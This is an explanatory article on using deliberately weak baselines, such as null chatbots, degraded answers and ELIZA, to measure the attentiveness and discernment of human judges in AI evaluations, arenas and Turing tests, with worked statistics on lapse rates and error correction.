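# Using deliberately weak baselines to test human judges of AI systems

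## What is a deliberately weak baseline, and what is it for?

A deliberately weak baseline is a system, answer, form of help or fixed strategy that researchers include in an evaluation because they already know it is poor. Much of what we know about the quality of AI systems comes from the verdicts of human judges (or raters), and those verdicts need checking too.

Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, built a deliberately weak chatbot as a control to test human judges. It ignored what the user typed and replied with random lines from unrelated dialogues, after replacing a run of words in each line with words from another dialogue. Each crowd worker held six conversations in shuffled order, five with genuine chatbots and one with the control. The researchers didn't tell them which was which. The workers then scored each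 conversation from 0 to 100 on seven statements, including one that the chatbot stayed on topic. In three rounds of the experiment, 30.5%, 44.0% and 31.0% of the workers failed to score the control significantly below the genuine chatbots.

The participants gave ratings, but if they had voted between the control and a real chatbot instead, the control would almost certainly have won some votes. Suppose it won one in ten. Those votes might come from people who clicked without reading, from people who liked something about the replies other than their quality, or from a badly chosen ballot question. The cause matters for interpreting every other score in the study.

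### Four settings in which people judge AI

In a chatbot arena, members of the public compare chatbots head to head. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known one, which opened in April 2023. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for the better one or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. That is too few to check any single voter against a control, so a weak baseline in an arena can only provide information about the voters as a group.

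Preference labelling feels much the same to the judge, but developers use the verdicts to train models. A developer shows someone two answers, records which one the person prefers, and uses many such records (preference labels) to push a model towards the preferred kind of answer. The group of labellers can be small. Chiang and colleagues list 143 people behind the 338,704 conversations in one dataset from the AI company Anthropic, an average of about 2,400 each, so one labeller's habits can have a large effect on a model.

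Debate is a proposed method for answering questions that a human judge could not settle alone. Either one model argues both for and against an answer, or two models or people each take a side, and the judge decides based on the strength of the arguments. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) note in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that a debater on the wrong side is under pressure to present the most compelling evidence for a wrong answer. This pressure is intended, because it brings out the best case for each side and makes the judge's task realistically hard.

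Debate is one method of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves at the task. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is an experimental design for testing such methods. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the researchers then check the result with experts or against known answers. Bowman and colleagues borrow Cotra's example of people without medical training trying to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature.

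### Kinds of weak baseline

Weak baselines come in four kinds. One is a *weak system*, which researchers present to the judges as an ordinary contestant. It may be a null system, whose output ignores the input, such as a bot that gives the same reply to everything. It may be a degraded system or answer, made worse in a known way, such as a correct summary into which the researchers have inserted three false dates. Or it may be obsolete, like the 1960s chatbot ELIZA or an early version of GPT-4. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied arena votes on frozen models, which are versions that never change. If verdicts on the same two frozen models shift over the months, the voters, their prompts or the platform must have changed.

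A baseline can be weak because the judge gets poor help or none. The weakest version leaves the judge unaided, and a stronger one provides one-sided advice. In consultancy, for example, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Researchers dispute whether consultancy is a fair baseline for evaluating debate.

A *fixed strategy* replaces judgment with a rule. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, a person who always accepts its answer scores 70%. This is the deference baseline, and a person working with the model improves on its accuracy only by scoring higher. Another such rule is "always pick the first answer." If the correct answer comes first in 60 of 100 items, this rule scores 60% without any reading, so a judge who scores 62% has shown very little skill.

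*Chance*, finally, is the score that blind guessing would earn: 50% with two possible answers, 25% with four.

Only the weak system tests the judges. It is known to be weak before anyone votes, so a good score must come from the judges or the question they were asked. The other baselines, which are unaided judges, fixed rules and guessing, test whether a method such as debate improves on them and whether the task leaves room for it to do so.

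To leave room for improvement, Bowman and colleagues wanted participants who would do poorly without the model on specialised exam questions and on questions about a long story, answered under a time limit. But one person in each group of five scored far higher unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on the exam questions, 89% against 49% on the story) and also beat the model's best result. The researchers left these two out of the reported results because people who already outperform the model are a poor test of whether its help works. Leaving them out is defensible, but it lowers the unaided baseline, and any gain over that baseline holds only for people who need the help.

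### Negative controls and known-good controls

A null chatbot is what experimental scientists call a negative control, a condition in which a sound procedure should find nothing. If the procedure finds something anyway, it is at fault. With a known-good control, a sound procedure should find something, such as a preference for a plainly better reply, and it counts against the procedure if it doesn't.

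Judges can pass either control for the wrong reason. Ji and colleagues point out that a worker who gives everything high scores will pass any check that consists only of good conversations, and in their experience many crowd workers try this. A check that consists only of bad conversations would also pass a worker who marks everything down. Their check avoids both problems by comparing each worker's scores for the control with that worker's scores for the genuine chatbots.

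A forced choice between a good and a bad reply has the same advantage. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) describes an entry test in which workers had to pick the clearly better reply in all four pairs and had two attempts at the test. A worker guessing at random would pass about 12% of the time (1 − (15/16)²). The test therefore screens out most careless workers, but it cannot ensure that the rest stay careful afterwards.

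Audio engineers have built both controls into a standard listening test. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, first issued the test in 2001 as MUSHRA, short for "multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor". In the current edition, ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), a listener scores several versions of the same excerpt from 0 to 100. The versions include the untouched original and two filtered copies called "anchors", all unlabelled. One anchor has no sound above 3.5 kHz, and the other has none above 7 kHz.

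The laboratory excludes any listener who scores the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the excerpts, or who scores the 7 kHz anchor above 90 on more than 15% of them. The rule doesn't use the much worse 3.5 kHz anchor, presumably because almost every listener would hear its flaws, so it couldn't separate good listeners from bad ones. If more than a quarter of the listeners score the 7 kHz anchor above 90 on some excerpt, the ITU treats this as a sign that the filter did that excerpt little harm, and nobody should be excluded over it. Researchers who test judges of chatbots should likewise make sure that the baseline really was weak before they blame the judges.

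Drug regulators face a related difficulty when a trial finds no difference between two treatments. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials*, international guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration published in 2001, is based on assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to "distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment". If a new drug does as well as an established one, the new drug may be effective, or neither drug may have worked under the conditions of the trial. One remedy is to add a third group that takes a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effect.

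The same argument applies to human judges of AI systems. Suppose judges do no better after reading a debate than they did unaided. Debate may be useless, or the judges may have been so careless that nothing would have helped them. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving a third group help that is sure to work, namely the full text of the story that the questions are about and time to read it. The FDA guidance also points out that careless work tends to blur differences, so it hurts a sponsor who wants to show that a drug is better. A sponsor who only wants to show that a drug is no worse has much less reason to prevent it. Similarly, a company that wants to present its cheap chatbot as equal to an expensive one would benefit from inattentive judges.

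### Three faults behind a surprising score

Inattention is the most obvious fault. Some share of verdicts, the lapse rate, may be unrelated to quality, as if the judge had tossed a coin. Under certain assumptions, a null system's score gives an estimate of that share. Random verdicts pull results towards an even split, so Chen and colleagues reason that if arena voters became less attentive, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes would move towards one half. Carelessness alone therefore will not raise a null system's score above 50%, provided the platform shuffles which answer appears on which side. Inattentive judges are not necessarily fast. In all three rounds of the experiment by Ji and colleagues, the workers who failed the check took slightly longer per conversation than those who passed (7.04 minutes against 6.53 in the first round), although their ratings agreed with one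 another little better than random numbers would.

Judge bias is a systematic preference for something other than the quality being measured, such as length or confidence. Even fully attentive judges may prefer a long summary with a false date to a short, correct one. Unlike random errors, bias can make a weak baseline win more than half of its comparisons with a better system. Random errors shrink the measured gap between the two systems but don't change which is ahead, so enough votes will show which is better. If a bias is strong enough to reverse the order, more votes only make the wrong result look more certain.

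Lastly, the question may not measure what the researchers intended. *A Large, Crowdsourced Evaluation of Gesture Generation Systems on Common Data* (Kucherenko, Jonell and colleagues, 2021) reports on the GENEA Challenge 2020, a joint evaluation of systems that generate gestures for animated characters. Raters scored how appropriate the gestures were for the speech. One condition paired a human actor's real movements with a different passage of his speech, so the gestures were unrelated to what he was saying. It received a median score of 56 out of 100, higher than any of the seven AI systems, which scored between 35 and 50. The actor's movements with the right speech scored 81.

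All 125 raters in the analysis had passed every attention check (the organisers removed another 40 who had not), and as a group they clearly told matched from mismatched movement, so inattention is a poor explanation here. More likely, they gave credit for natural motion, although they had been told to disregard it. The organisers acknowledge this, and add that fitting gestures to speech may also be harder for the AI systems than producing natural motion.

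Kucherenko, Wolfert and colleagues (2023) changed the evaluation for the next round, described in *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge*. Raters now compare motion that matches the speech with mismatched motion from the same source, as *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (2024) explains. The quality of the movement therefore largely cancels out, and a system that doesn't use the speech should score near an even split. The 2022 raters found some of the AI motion more human-like than the human recordings, but all of it far less appropriate to the speech. According to *Reality Check* (2026), many systems still often score near chance on this comparison. Stricter attention checks in 2020 would not have revealed any of this, because the raters were already paying attention.

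### Win rates and Elo ratings

The simplest summary of a set of votes is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins, usually with ties left out. A null chatbot that takes 10 of 100 votes against a real one has a win rate of 10%. The figure depends on the opponent, however, and an arena with dozens of models needs a common scale. Chatbot Arena at first used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each model has a number R, and the gap between two numbers predicts how often one model beats the other:

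P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings predict that each model wins half the time. After each vote, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and both change more if the result was unexpected. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) published its first leaderboard after a week of voting. The best of the nine models had a rating of 1169 and the worst had 858. That 311-point gap predicts that the worst model wins 14% of its meetings with the best.

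The formula can also convert a win rate into a rating gap. A win rate of 10% puts the null chatbot about 382 points below its opponent, 5% about 512 points below, and 1% about 798. A few stray votes can therefore move a very weak system by hundreds of points. Going from 1% to 5% adds nearly 290 points, while going from 50% to 54% adds 28.

Chatbot Arena has since replaced Elo with the closely related Bradley–Terry model, which Chiang and colleagues consider better for statistical estimation. It uses the same curve in different units, and it also assumes that one number per model can predict every pairing. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 1.8 million arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied. A win rate calculated from two ratings is therefore a prediction,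 and for a weak baseline it is safer to count its actual votes against the opponent.

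## How does a baseline's score become an estimate of judge error?

To turn a null system's win rate into a lapse rate, researchers have to assume that each vote is either a real comparison or a coin toss. Call the share of coin tosses e, and let p be the system's true win rate, the one it would have if every judge paid attention. The system wins a fraction p of the real comparisons and half of the coin tosses, so its observed win rate is

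w = (1 − e)p + e/2

A null system that should always lose has p = 0, so w = e/2 and e = 2w. The lapse rate is twice the win rate because half of the careless votes go to the null system's opponent and look like sensible verdicts.

Machine-learning researchers have used this mixture without measuring e. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make some mistakes when one clip is far better than the other. Researchers could measure this figure with a null system.

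### A worked example

In a hypothetical arena without ties, a null chatbot wins 48 of 400 votes against real chatbots. Its win rate is 12%, so the estimated lapse rate is twice that, or 24%. The standard error of the win rate is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400), or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval for the win rate is 1.96 standard errors either way, from 8.8% to 15.2%. Doubling both ends gives an interval of about 18% to 30% for the lapse rate.

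Suppose the same voters prefer chatbot A to chatbot B 62% of the time. Rearranging the formula gives A's true win rate:

p = (w − e/2) / (1 − e) = (0.62 − 0.12) / 0.76 = 65.8%

On the Elo scale, A's lead grows from about 85 points to about 114. The lead would be about 104 points at one end of the interval for the lapse rate and about 125 at the other.

The correction cannot recover the information lost to careless voting. If voters also compared A and B 400 times, the observed 62% has a margin of error of about 4.8 percentage points, and dividing by 0.76 increases that to 6.3. The researchers would need about 80% more votes to be as sure of the result as they would be with fully attentive voters.

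Subtracting one half from both sides of the original formula shows why coin tosses do not by themselves put the wrong system ahead:

w − 1/2 = (1 − e)(p − 1/2)

Random votes only multiply A's margin over an even split by a positive number, which is 0.76 at a lapse rate of 24%. Large Elo gaps shrink most. At that rate, even a system that should win every vote wins only 88% of them, so no observed gap can exceed about 346 points.

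The ranking is reliable only if careless votes are spread evenly across the comparisons. Suppose chatbot A deserves to beat a third chatbot 70% of the time and chatbot B deserves to beat it 60% of the time. If 60% of the votes on A are random and none of the votes on B are, A's observed win rate is 58%, and B ranks above A.

### When the estimated lapse rate is wrong

Many ballots allow ties. A Chatbot Arena voter has four buttons, so someone who presses them at random votes for the null system only a quarter of the time. If researchers discard the ties, doubling the null system's win rate still gives the random share of the remaining votes, but it understates the random share of all votes. For example, if 24% of all votes were random and attentive voters never chose a tie, the estimate would be about 14%.

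*Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) follows Chatbot Arena in counting a draw as half a win. This solves the problem with random clickers, but it also gives the null system half a win whenever an attentive voter chooses "both are bad" because the genuine chatbot failed too. If one vote in ten is like this, the null system scores 5% and the estimated lapse rate is 10%, even if nobody clicked at random.

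Some careless people always click on the left. If the platform shuffles the positions, they give the null system half of their votes, as coin tossers do, and the estimate still holds. If the null system always appeared on the right, they would never vote for it and would look attentive. Researchers can detect this habit by comparing the null system's win rates on the left and right. Coin tossers in the invented arena would give it about 12% on both sides, while people who always click left would give it 24% on the left and 0% on the right.

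A more direct check is to show judges the same pair of answers twice, with the sides swapped. In Chatbot Arena data, Dekoninck and colleagues estimated that position shifted ratings by about 3 points with human voters, and answer length shifted them by about 41. With model judges, the estimated effect of position was about 38 points.

A lapse rate of 24% could mean that all raters lapse occasionally, or that a quarter of them never read anything. We can distinguish the two by looking at each rater's votes. Suppose 20 raters each judged the null system 20 times. If they all lapse equally often, most of them will have voted for it between one and four times. If five guess at random and the other fifteen read carefully, the five will have voted for it about ten times each and the others will never have voted for it.

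In the second case, the researchers can drop the five careless raters and use the remaining votes uncorrected. But they should no longer trust the interval of 18% to 30%, because it treats the 400 votes as independent. With five careless raters out of 20, the careless share of the wider pool could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

Checking an individual rater takes many votes from that person. In *Psychophysics with children*, a study of perception, each participant had 16 very easy trials. Most made no errors, and the others generally made one or two. Using the same doubling rule, the researchers estimated lapse rates of 12.5% for one error and 25% for two. However, one error in 16 is compatible with any lapse rate from almost zero to about 60%.

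The estimate is also wrong if judges sometimes deliberately prefer the null system. A chatbot that always replies "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" may win deliberate votes when the prompt is offensive. If its true win rate p is 3% instead of zero, an observed win rate w of 12% implies a lapse rate of 19%, not 24%. Since p cannot be negative, 2w is the highest lapse rate that fits the data, provided careless votes split evenly.

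Researchers can narrow this down by running several null systems that differ in one respect, such as a short fixed reply and a long one in the same tone. Judges who vote at random would choose both equally often. If the short reply wins 6% of its comparisons and the long one 18%, the lapse rate is at most 12%, because random votes go to the null system half the time. Lapses then account for at most 6 of the long reply's 18 percentage points, so at least two thirds of its winning votes came from people who preferred it.

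Even a correct lapse rate may not apply to every comparison in a study. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, trained 17 rats to report whether clicks, flashes or both came at a fast or slow rate. The average lapse rate was 6% with both signals, 17% with flashes alone and 21% with clicks alone. Further tests suggested that the rats were trying out the other response when they were unsure which would earn a reward, rather than simply being inattentive. People who judge chatbots have different reasons to lapse, but they may well give up more often on a long program than on a short joke.

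### Attention and discernment

A judge who never votes for a null system is paying attention, but may still be unable to tell a good answer from a slightly better one. Psychologists separate these abilities with a psychometric function, a curve that relates the share of correct responses to the size of the difference a person has to detect. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, write it as

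ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x)

Here x is the size of the difference, and γ is the score from guessing, which is 0.5 with two options. F(x) rises from 0 to 1 as the difference grows, and its position and steepness describe the person's discernment. The lapse parameter λ is the share of responses that are still wrong however large the difference becomes. With two options, half of careless responses are right by luck, so λ = e/2, where e is the share of responses that are careless.

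The voters in the invented arena have λ = 0.12. Wichmann and Hill say that an observer whose true value is above 0.06 needs encouragement or possibly replacement. Their standard comes from laboratory tests of perception, and keeping people attentive is presumably harder when they read long answers.

A null system is so bad that F(x) is practically 1, so its win rate depends only on λ. Two judges could both vote against it 94% of the time and still differ greatly in how well they detect small flaws. If two versions of an answer differ only in one wrong date, the first judge might choose the correct version 85% of the time and the second 55%.

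Researchers still need very easy comparisons to estimate the rest of the curve. Wichmann and Hill describe an observer who gets every trial right in the easiest block until the last one, when he blinks and guesses wrong. If the researchers assume that the lapse rate, λ, is zero, this single error cuts the estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560, so the observer seems much less discerning. If they let λ vary, the estimate changes only slightly, to 1.062. But letting λ vary works only if the study includes enough easy trials. The website of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting such curves, discusses an analysis that went wrong because the data contained almost no information about λ.

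Errors that look like lapses of attention may also come from an inability to do the task. In *Deficits in the pitch sensitivity of cochlear-implanted children speaking English or Mandarin*, some listeners could not beat chance even with the largest difference in pitch, so the researchers took a high lapse rate (λ) as a measure of how hard the task was. Similarly, a judge who cannot program would do no better than chance when comparing working code with broken code, however carefully they looked.

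### A ladder of flaws

Researchers can measure discernment by taking a good answer and making a series of copies, each worse than the last by a known amount. Judges then compare each copy with the original. The two filtered recordings in the ITU's listening test are a short series of this kind. The table shows invented results for a longer one.

| Flaw in the copy | Judges who chose the original | Corrected for lapses |
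|---|---|---|
| One false date | 58% | 61% |
| Two false dates | 68% | 74% |
| Four false dates | 82% | 92% |
| Eight false dates | 88% | 100% |
| Unrelated text | 88% | 100% |

The scores stop rising at 88%, so the lapse rate is again 24%. Eight false dates score no higher than unrelated text, so judges who are paying attention evidently notice both every time. The same formula as before gives the corrected scores. It applies here because lapses only compress the curve vertically, as *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* explains.

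A common measure of discernment is the difference at which people are right 75% of the time, halfway between chance and perfect accuracy. After correction, these judges reach 75% at a difference of just over two false dates. Without the correction, the figure would be three, which would make the judges seem less discerning than they are.

The copies should differ in only one respect. If those with more false dates are also shorter, researchers cannot tell whether judges noticed the errors or the length. Different kinds of damage need separate ladders. *What is Good?* (2026) degraded passages by famous novelists in several ways and had AI models score the results. Changes to vocabulary lowered scores by an average of 0.41 points, and changes to structure lowered them by 2.78. Scores for Virginia Woolf's prose fell sharply once it lost her distinctive voice, while García Márquez's fell little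 after most single changes. Steps that seem equal to the researcher may therefore have very different effects on judges' scores, and a pilot study can show where more steps are needed.

### Two kinds of error

Unlike coin tosses, real judges often err more in one direction. For example, they may accept wrong answers more readily than they reject right ones. Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests, and in 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction that uses a test's sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative).

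For a judge who marks answers as correct or incorrect, sensitivity (q₁) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity (q₀) is the share of incorrect answers that the judge rejects. If the true share of correct answers is θ, the share that the judge accepts is

w = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (w + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The lapse-rate formula is the special case where q₀ and q₁ both equal 1 − e/2. Setting both to 0.88 and w to 0.62 again gives 65.8%.

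*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) works through a medical example. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, 12 tested positive on a rapid HIV test, or 5.3%. With a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, the corrected estimate is 2.4%, because false alarms would account for more than half of the positive results. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, mainly because the specificity came from only 32 people without HIV. A study of judges that relies on a few dozen control items would have the same weakness.

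*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to AI models that judge other models' answers. The researchers estimate the model judge's sensitivity and specificity on a calibration set labeled by people, then use them to correct the score it gives on a larger test set. Without this correction, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 overstates a system's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the figure is higher. The confidence interval accounts for uncertainty from both sets.

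In a test on Chatbot Arena data, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes as the truth, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. But none of the seven model judges examined on these data was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based on the human labels alone. Under the method's formula, a judge needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 85% to achieve that, even in the most favourable case.

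Lee and colleagues treat human verdicts as the truth, so their method corrects models' verdicts towards human ones. To correct the human verdicts, researchers need items whose right answer they know by other means. Degraded answers work because whoever inserted the false dates knows which version is better.

No formula helps if the judge never reports a flaw. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that flagged no defects in an AI agent's work, which could still have contained any number of defects that the judge cannot detect.

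### Why error rates from easy pairs fail on hard ones

Researchers need the judges' error rate on the kind of comparison they want to correct, and a null system provides it only for obvious differences. Suppose judges pick the better answer in 88% of easy pairs but only 65% of hard ones, and chatbot A gives the better answer in 80% of the hard pairs. Judges will then vote for A in 59% of the hard pairs (0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20). Correcting this with the easy-pair figure gives 62%, while the hard-pair figure gives the true 80%. The hard-pair correction is also much noisier, because it divides by 0.30 (0.65 − 0.35) instead of 0.76 (0.88 − 0.12). With 400 votes, its margin of error is about 16 percentage points.

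Real differences can be even larger. In *From Alarms to Probabilities*, people reviewed recordings of industrial machines for signs of a fault. The researchers estimated that reviewers raised false alarms on 5% to 10% of normal recordings in the easy-to-judge groups, but the rate was 57.9% in a blind test on hard cases. So the researchers corrected each group of recordings separately, using a range of plausible error rates.

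A judge's error rates can also differ between the systems being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two AI models on biology questions with known answers. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the second, but one model judge's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points.

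The judge was much worse at grading the first model's answers. The quantity q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.09 for that model and 0.38 for the other. The correction divides by this quantity, so it magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. A different method that calibrated the judge separately on each model ranked the models correctly but estimated the lead at about 14 points. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's error rates may vary with an answer's length or style, and suggest, for example, estimating them separately for short and long answers.

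Baselines that obviously lose are still useful, because mistakes on easy pairs do the most damage to a ranking. Brocai and Becker (2026) point out in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that under the Bradley–Terry model the verdict on a close pair is nearly random, while a wrong verdict on a lopsided pair is strong evidence of judge error. They tested six model judges on two collections of texts that people had rated, showing each pair twice with the order swapped. A judge's consistency on the most lopsided pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with how well its ranking matched the human one, compared with 0.25 for consistency on the closest pairs. If the same holds for people, a low lapse rate is good evidence that a leaderboard is in roughly the right order, but not that the system in first place is better than the one in second.

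Researchers who want to test people on hard pairs cannot rely on AI models to find them. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compared how hard it was for people and for models to judge various aspects of 1,600 summaries. After allowing for the summaries' quality, the correlation was only 0.145. With a ladder of flaws, researchers can instead use the verdicts of the people they are testing to measure how hard each step is.

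## Do people notice when a chatbot is built to be bad?

Most people do. In three Turing tests held between 2023 and 2025, judges who talked to ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, recognised it as a machine more than three quarters of the time. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, between 56% and 70% of crowd workers scored the control chatbot, which garbled its replies, significantly below the genuine ones. The remaining judges are harder to interpret, because a careless judge can give the same verdict as one with an odd but sincere reason.

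### ELIZA in the Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell which is which. But interrogators who guess at random also fail to tell them apart, so any machine can pass if the interrogators are careless.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, added ELIZA to their Turing tests to check whether judges were just guessing. ELIZA looks for patterns in what the user types and fills in ready-made templates, in the manner of a psychotherapist. If judges can identify ELIZA as a machine but not a modern model, guessing cannot explain the modern model's success. The comparison also measures the "ELIZA effect", people's tendency to see human qualities in very simple programs.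 An earlier public test with two-minute chats had no such baseline, and Jones and Bergen point out that its participants may have been inattentive.

The first of the three tests, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), ran on a public website. It recruited volunteers through social media and analysed 4,730 games. In each game, an interrogator talked for up to five minutes to one "witness", either a person or an AI system, and then said which it was. The second test, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), kept this two-party design but was better controlled. Jones and Bergen paid participants from the recruitment platform Prolific, assigned them to witnesses at random and registered their own predictions in advance. Each of the 402 interrogators played one game, which gave about 100 games for each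 kind of witness.

For the third, Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, returned to Turing's three-party design. The interrogator talked to a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen and had to choose the human. 126 undergraduates and 158 Prolific workers took turns as interrogator and human witness, playing 1,023 games in all. The study appeared in PNAS in 2026. By then the researchers had added a replication with 15-minute conversations, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

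The table gives the share of games in which interrogators decided the witness was human. A "persona" is a prompt to write like a particular kind of person, here a young introvert who uses slang.

| Witness | 2023, two-party | 2024, two-party | 2025, three-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5–20%, depending on prompt | 50% | – |
| GPT-4 | 6–50%, depending on prompt | 54% | – |
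| GPT-4o, no persona | – | – | 21% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | – | – | 36% |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | – | – | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | – | – | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | – | – | 56% |
| Real people | 66% | 67% | the remainder of each game |

In the 2024 test, the 95% interval for ELIZA's result was 15% to 31%, below the 50% that guessing would produce. GPT-4's interval was 44% to 63%, which includes 50%. Jones and Bergen had decided beforehand that GPT-4 would pass only if its interval included 50% and ELIZA's was below 50%.

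ELIZA also helps in comparing the two-party tests. GPT-3.5 did far better in 2024 than in 2023. The researchers had switched to a newer version and revised their most successful prompt, which more likely explains the improvement than the use of paid participants instead of volunteers. If the paid participants had been easier to fool, ELIZA's score would probably have risen too, but it was the same in both years, and the score for real people rose by only one point.

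### How many verdicts were guesses?

The three-party test is a forced choice between two witnesses, so the doubling rule for lapse rates applies. ELIZA won 23% of its games, so up to 46% of the verdicts could have been guesses if ELIZA persuaded no attentive judge. This estimate comes from only 133 games, and its 95% interval runs from about 32% to 61%.

The rule is less reliable for the two-party tests, because someone guessing "human" or "AI" may not choose each answer half the time. Jones and Bergen noticed that the 2023 volunteers tended to answer "AI". A careless interrogator who always gave that answer would always be right about ELIZA, and so would appear attentive.

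A lapse rate of 46% would make the other results strange. GPT-4.5 with a persona won 73% of its games. If 46% of those verdicts were guesses, attentive judges must have preferred it to a real person 93% of the time. Among the Prolific workers, ELIZA won 27% of its games, which would imply that 55% of verdicts were guesses. Since guessers choose the real person half the time, no system could then win more than 73%, yet GPT-4.5 won 75.5%. The discrepancy is small enough to be chance, but a more natural explanation is that some judges chose ELIZA deliberately.

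The study cannot show whether a few people guessed all the time or many people guessed occasionally, because each interrogator met ELIZA at most once. The confidence ratings are partial evidence. In games with ELIZA, less confident interrogators tended to be wrong more often, which fits with some of them knowing they were guessing. But others chose ELIZA as the human and said they were 99% or 100% confident.

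### Why some judges chose ELIZA

Some interrogators in the 2023 test explained in a text box that they thought ELIZA was "too bad" to be a current AI model. Jones and Bergen suggest that ELIZA also succeeded because, unlike typical language models, it is neither wordy nor eager to help, and because its noncommittal replies rarely contain a factual mistake. Some human witnesses in that test also pretended to be machines for fun, so a strange reply was weaker evidence of a machine than usual.

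The explanations from 2025 are similar. One interrogator, completely sure, took ELIZA for a typical confused person who didn't know what to talk about. Another judged it human because it wasn't helping, "which AI doesn't know how to do". Others cited its sarcasm or rudeness. Jones and Bergen accept that some interrogators may have been gullible or inattentive, but conclude that many chose ELIZA because it did not behave as they expected an AI system to.

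ELIZA may have done as well as GPT-4o because judges were looking for signs of an AI assistant, such as polish and constant helpfulness, rather than for competence. The two-point difference between the systems has a margin of error of about ten points, so neither was clearly ahead. GPT-4o is much better at holding a conversation and should have won far more often if judges had been looking for competence. It was prompted to convince the interrogator that it was human but was given no character to play, so judges could have recognized it by its assistant-like manner. ELIZA would have gained some votes by lacking that manner and lost many more by making little sense.

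The win rates alone cannot rule out that both systems had reached the lowest score that careless judges allow. If 42% to 46% of verdicts were guesses, a system that never fooled an attentive judge would still win 21% to 23%, however competent it was. The written explanations count against this possibility, as does the effect of the persona prompt, which raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% without making the model more knowledgeable. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, compared with 61% for small talk. Verdicts that took a witness's ignorance as a sign of humanity were among the most accurate.

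How weak a baseline ELIZA is depends on what judges are asked. It would presumably do very badly if people voted on which reply was more helpful, but a judge trying to identify the human may reasonably take unhelpfulness as a sign that ELIZA is human. The mismatched gestures in the GENEA Challenge posed the same problem, because they fit the speech poorly but looked natural.

Judges can still recognise ELIZA when they only read transcripts and can't ask questions. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had 109 students each read 50 of 500 transcripts from the 2023 test. The students identified ELIZA as a machine 85% of the time, but only 48.6% of their verdicts overall were right. They judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human more often (78%) than real people (58%).

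The researchers also gave the transcripts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and neither model ever mistook ELIZA for a person. But GPT-4 classified only 36.4% of all the transcripts correctly, well below chance, because it usually took people for machines and machines for people. A judge with a lapse rate of zero on an obvious baseline can therefore still do worse than chance on the main comparison.

### Dropping workers who cannot tell

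ELIZA responds to what people type, which gives a generous judge some basis for a favorable verdict. The control built by Ji and colleagues doesn't respond to what people type, so a high score for it is better evidence that the judge was careless. Jones and Bergen kept every verdict on ELIZA and used the total to check their experiment, whereas Ji and colleagues used their control to decide whose ratings to keep.

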